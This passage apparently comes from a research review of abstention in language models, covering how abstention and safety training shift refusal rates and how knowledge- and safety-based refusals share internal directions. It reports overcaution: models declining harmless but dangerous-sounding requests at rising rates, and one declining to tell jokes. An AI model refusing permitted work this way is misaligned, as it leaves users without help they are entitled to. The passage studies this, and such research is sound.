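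The safety data also teaches models to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, which might explain Llama's loss of abstention. Llama declined 60% of such requests after abstention training and 15% after the safety training that followed. But Qwen's rate fell from 55% to 18% and it kept its abstention, so this can't be the whole explanation. When safety training came first, Llama abstained on 82% of Natural Questions and answered only 9% correctly. A developer would have to measure the default again after every training stage, because three models given the same two kinds of training ended up with different abstention behavior.

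The effect can also fade within a single finetuning run. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the examples that their ranking predicted would encourage abstention, abstention often rose sharply early in training, then fell partway back. When they rewrote the examples at the other end of the ranking, the effect tended to grow later in the run.

### Whether "I don't know" reports a state of knowledge

A model could learn to say "I don't know" in certain situations regardless of what it knows. If the phrase does reflect its knowledge, it should appear less often when the model knows more. The token Lee and colleagues used followed this pattern on new short factual questions, where the model flagged fewer answers the better the base model had known the fact.

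Adding a passage with the relevant information to the prompt reduced the share of correct answers that the model flagged from 11.4% to 3.5% on HaluEval and from 3.7% to 1.4% on SciQ. The model had not been trained with such passages, so its flags seem to depend on what it can answer at the time, whether the information comes from its parameters or the prompt.

Other evidence suggests that declining is partly separate from the reason given. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* used 213 sets of matching prompts, which included questions about things that do not exist, sensitive requests, and harmless, answerable versions of both. Missing knowledge and safety concerns shifted the models' internal states in similar directions (cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79). A clear difference between the two reasons appeared only in the last layers, where the shared direction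 favoured words such as "sorry" and the remaining difference separated words like "presently" from words like "illegal". The paper describes this as the model committing to decline and then specifying why.

The two studies selected their prompts differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the near-zero cosine that Du and Hu found. The 213 sets include only questions about missing knowledge and sensitive requests that all six tested models declined. Du and Hu chose prompts by whether an answer existed, and their models often answered the impossible ones. The shared direction may therefore correspond to declining, which comes after recognition and often doesn't happen even when recognition does. The studies also computed their directions differently, so the comparison is not exact.

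The shared direction can make a model abstain without changing what it knows. When the researchers added the directions for declining to the models' internal states, the models declined more of the questions they had previously answered, although the effect was much larger in Llama than in Gemma. The part specific to missing knowledge also led the models to give a lack of information as their reason for declining. Abstention training seems to have similar side effects. It raised the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that were declined from 26% to 60% in Llama and from 35% to 55% in Qwen, but lowered it from 83% to 69% in Gemma.

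Even a single model can therefore use the same words when it lacks knowledge and when it doesn't. The Recall Rewrite model, for example, declined to describe obscure people but also declined to tell jokes, and a user can't distinguish these cases from the wording alone. A user can infer even less from the absence of "I don't know", because a model that recognises a name can fail to abstain even when it lacks the fact itself.
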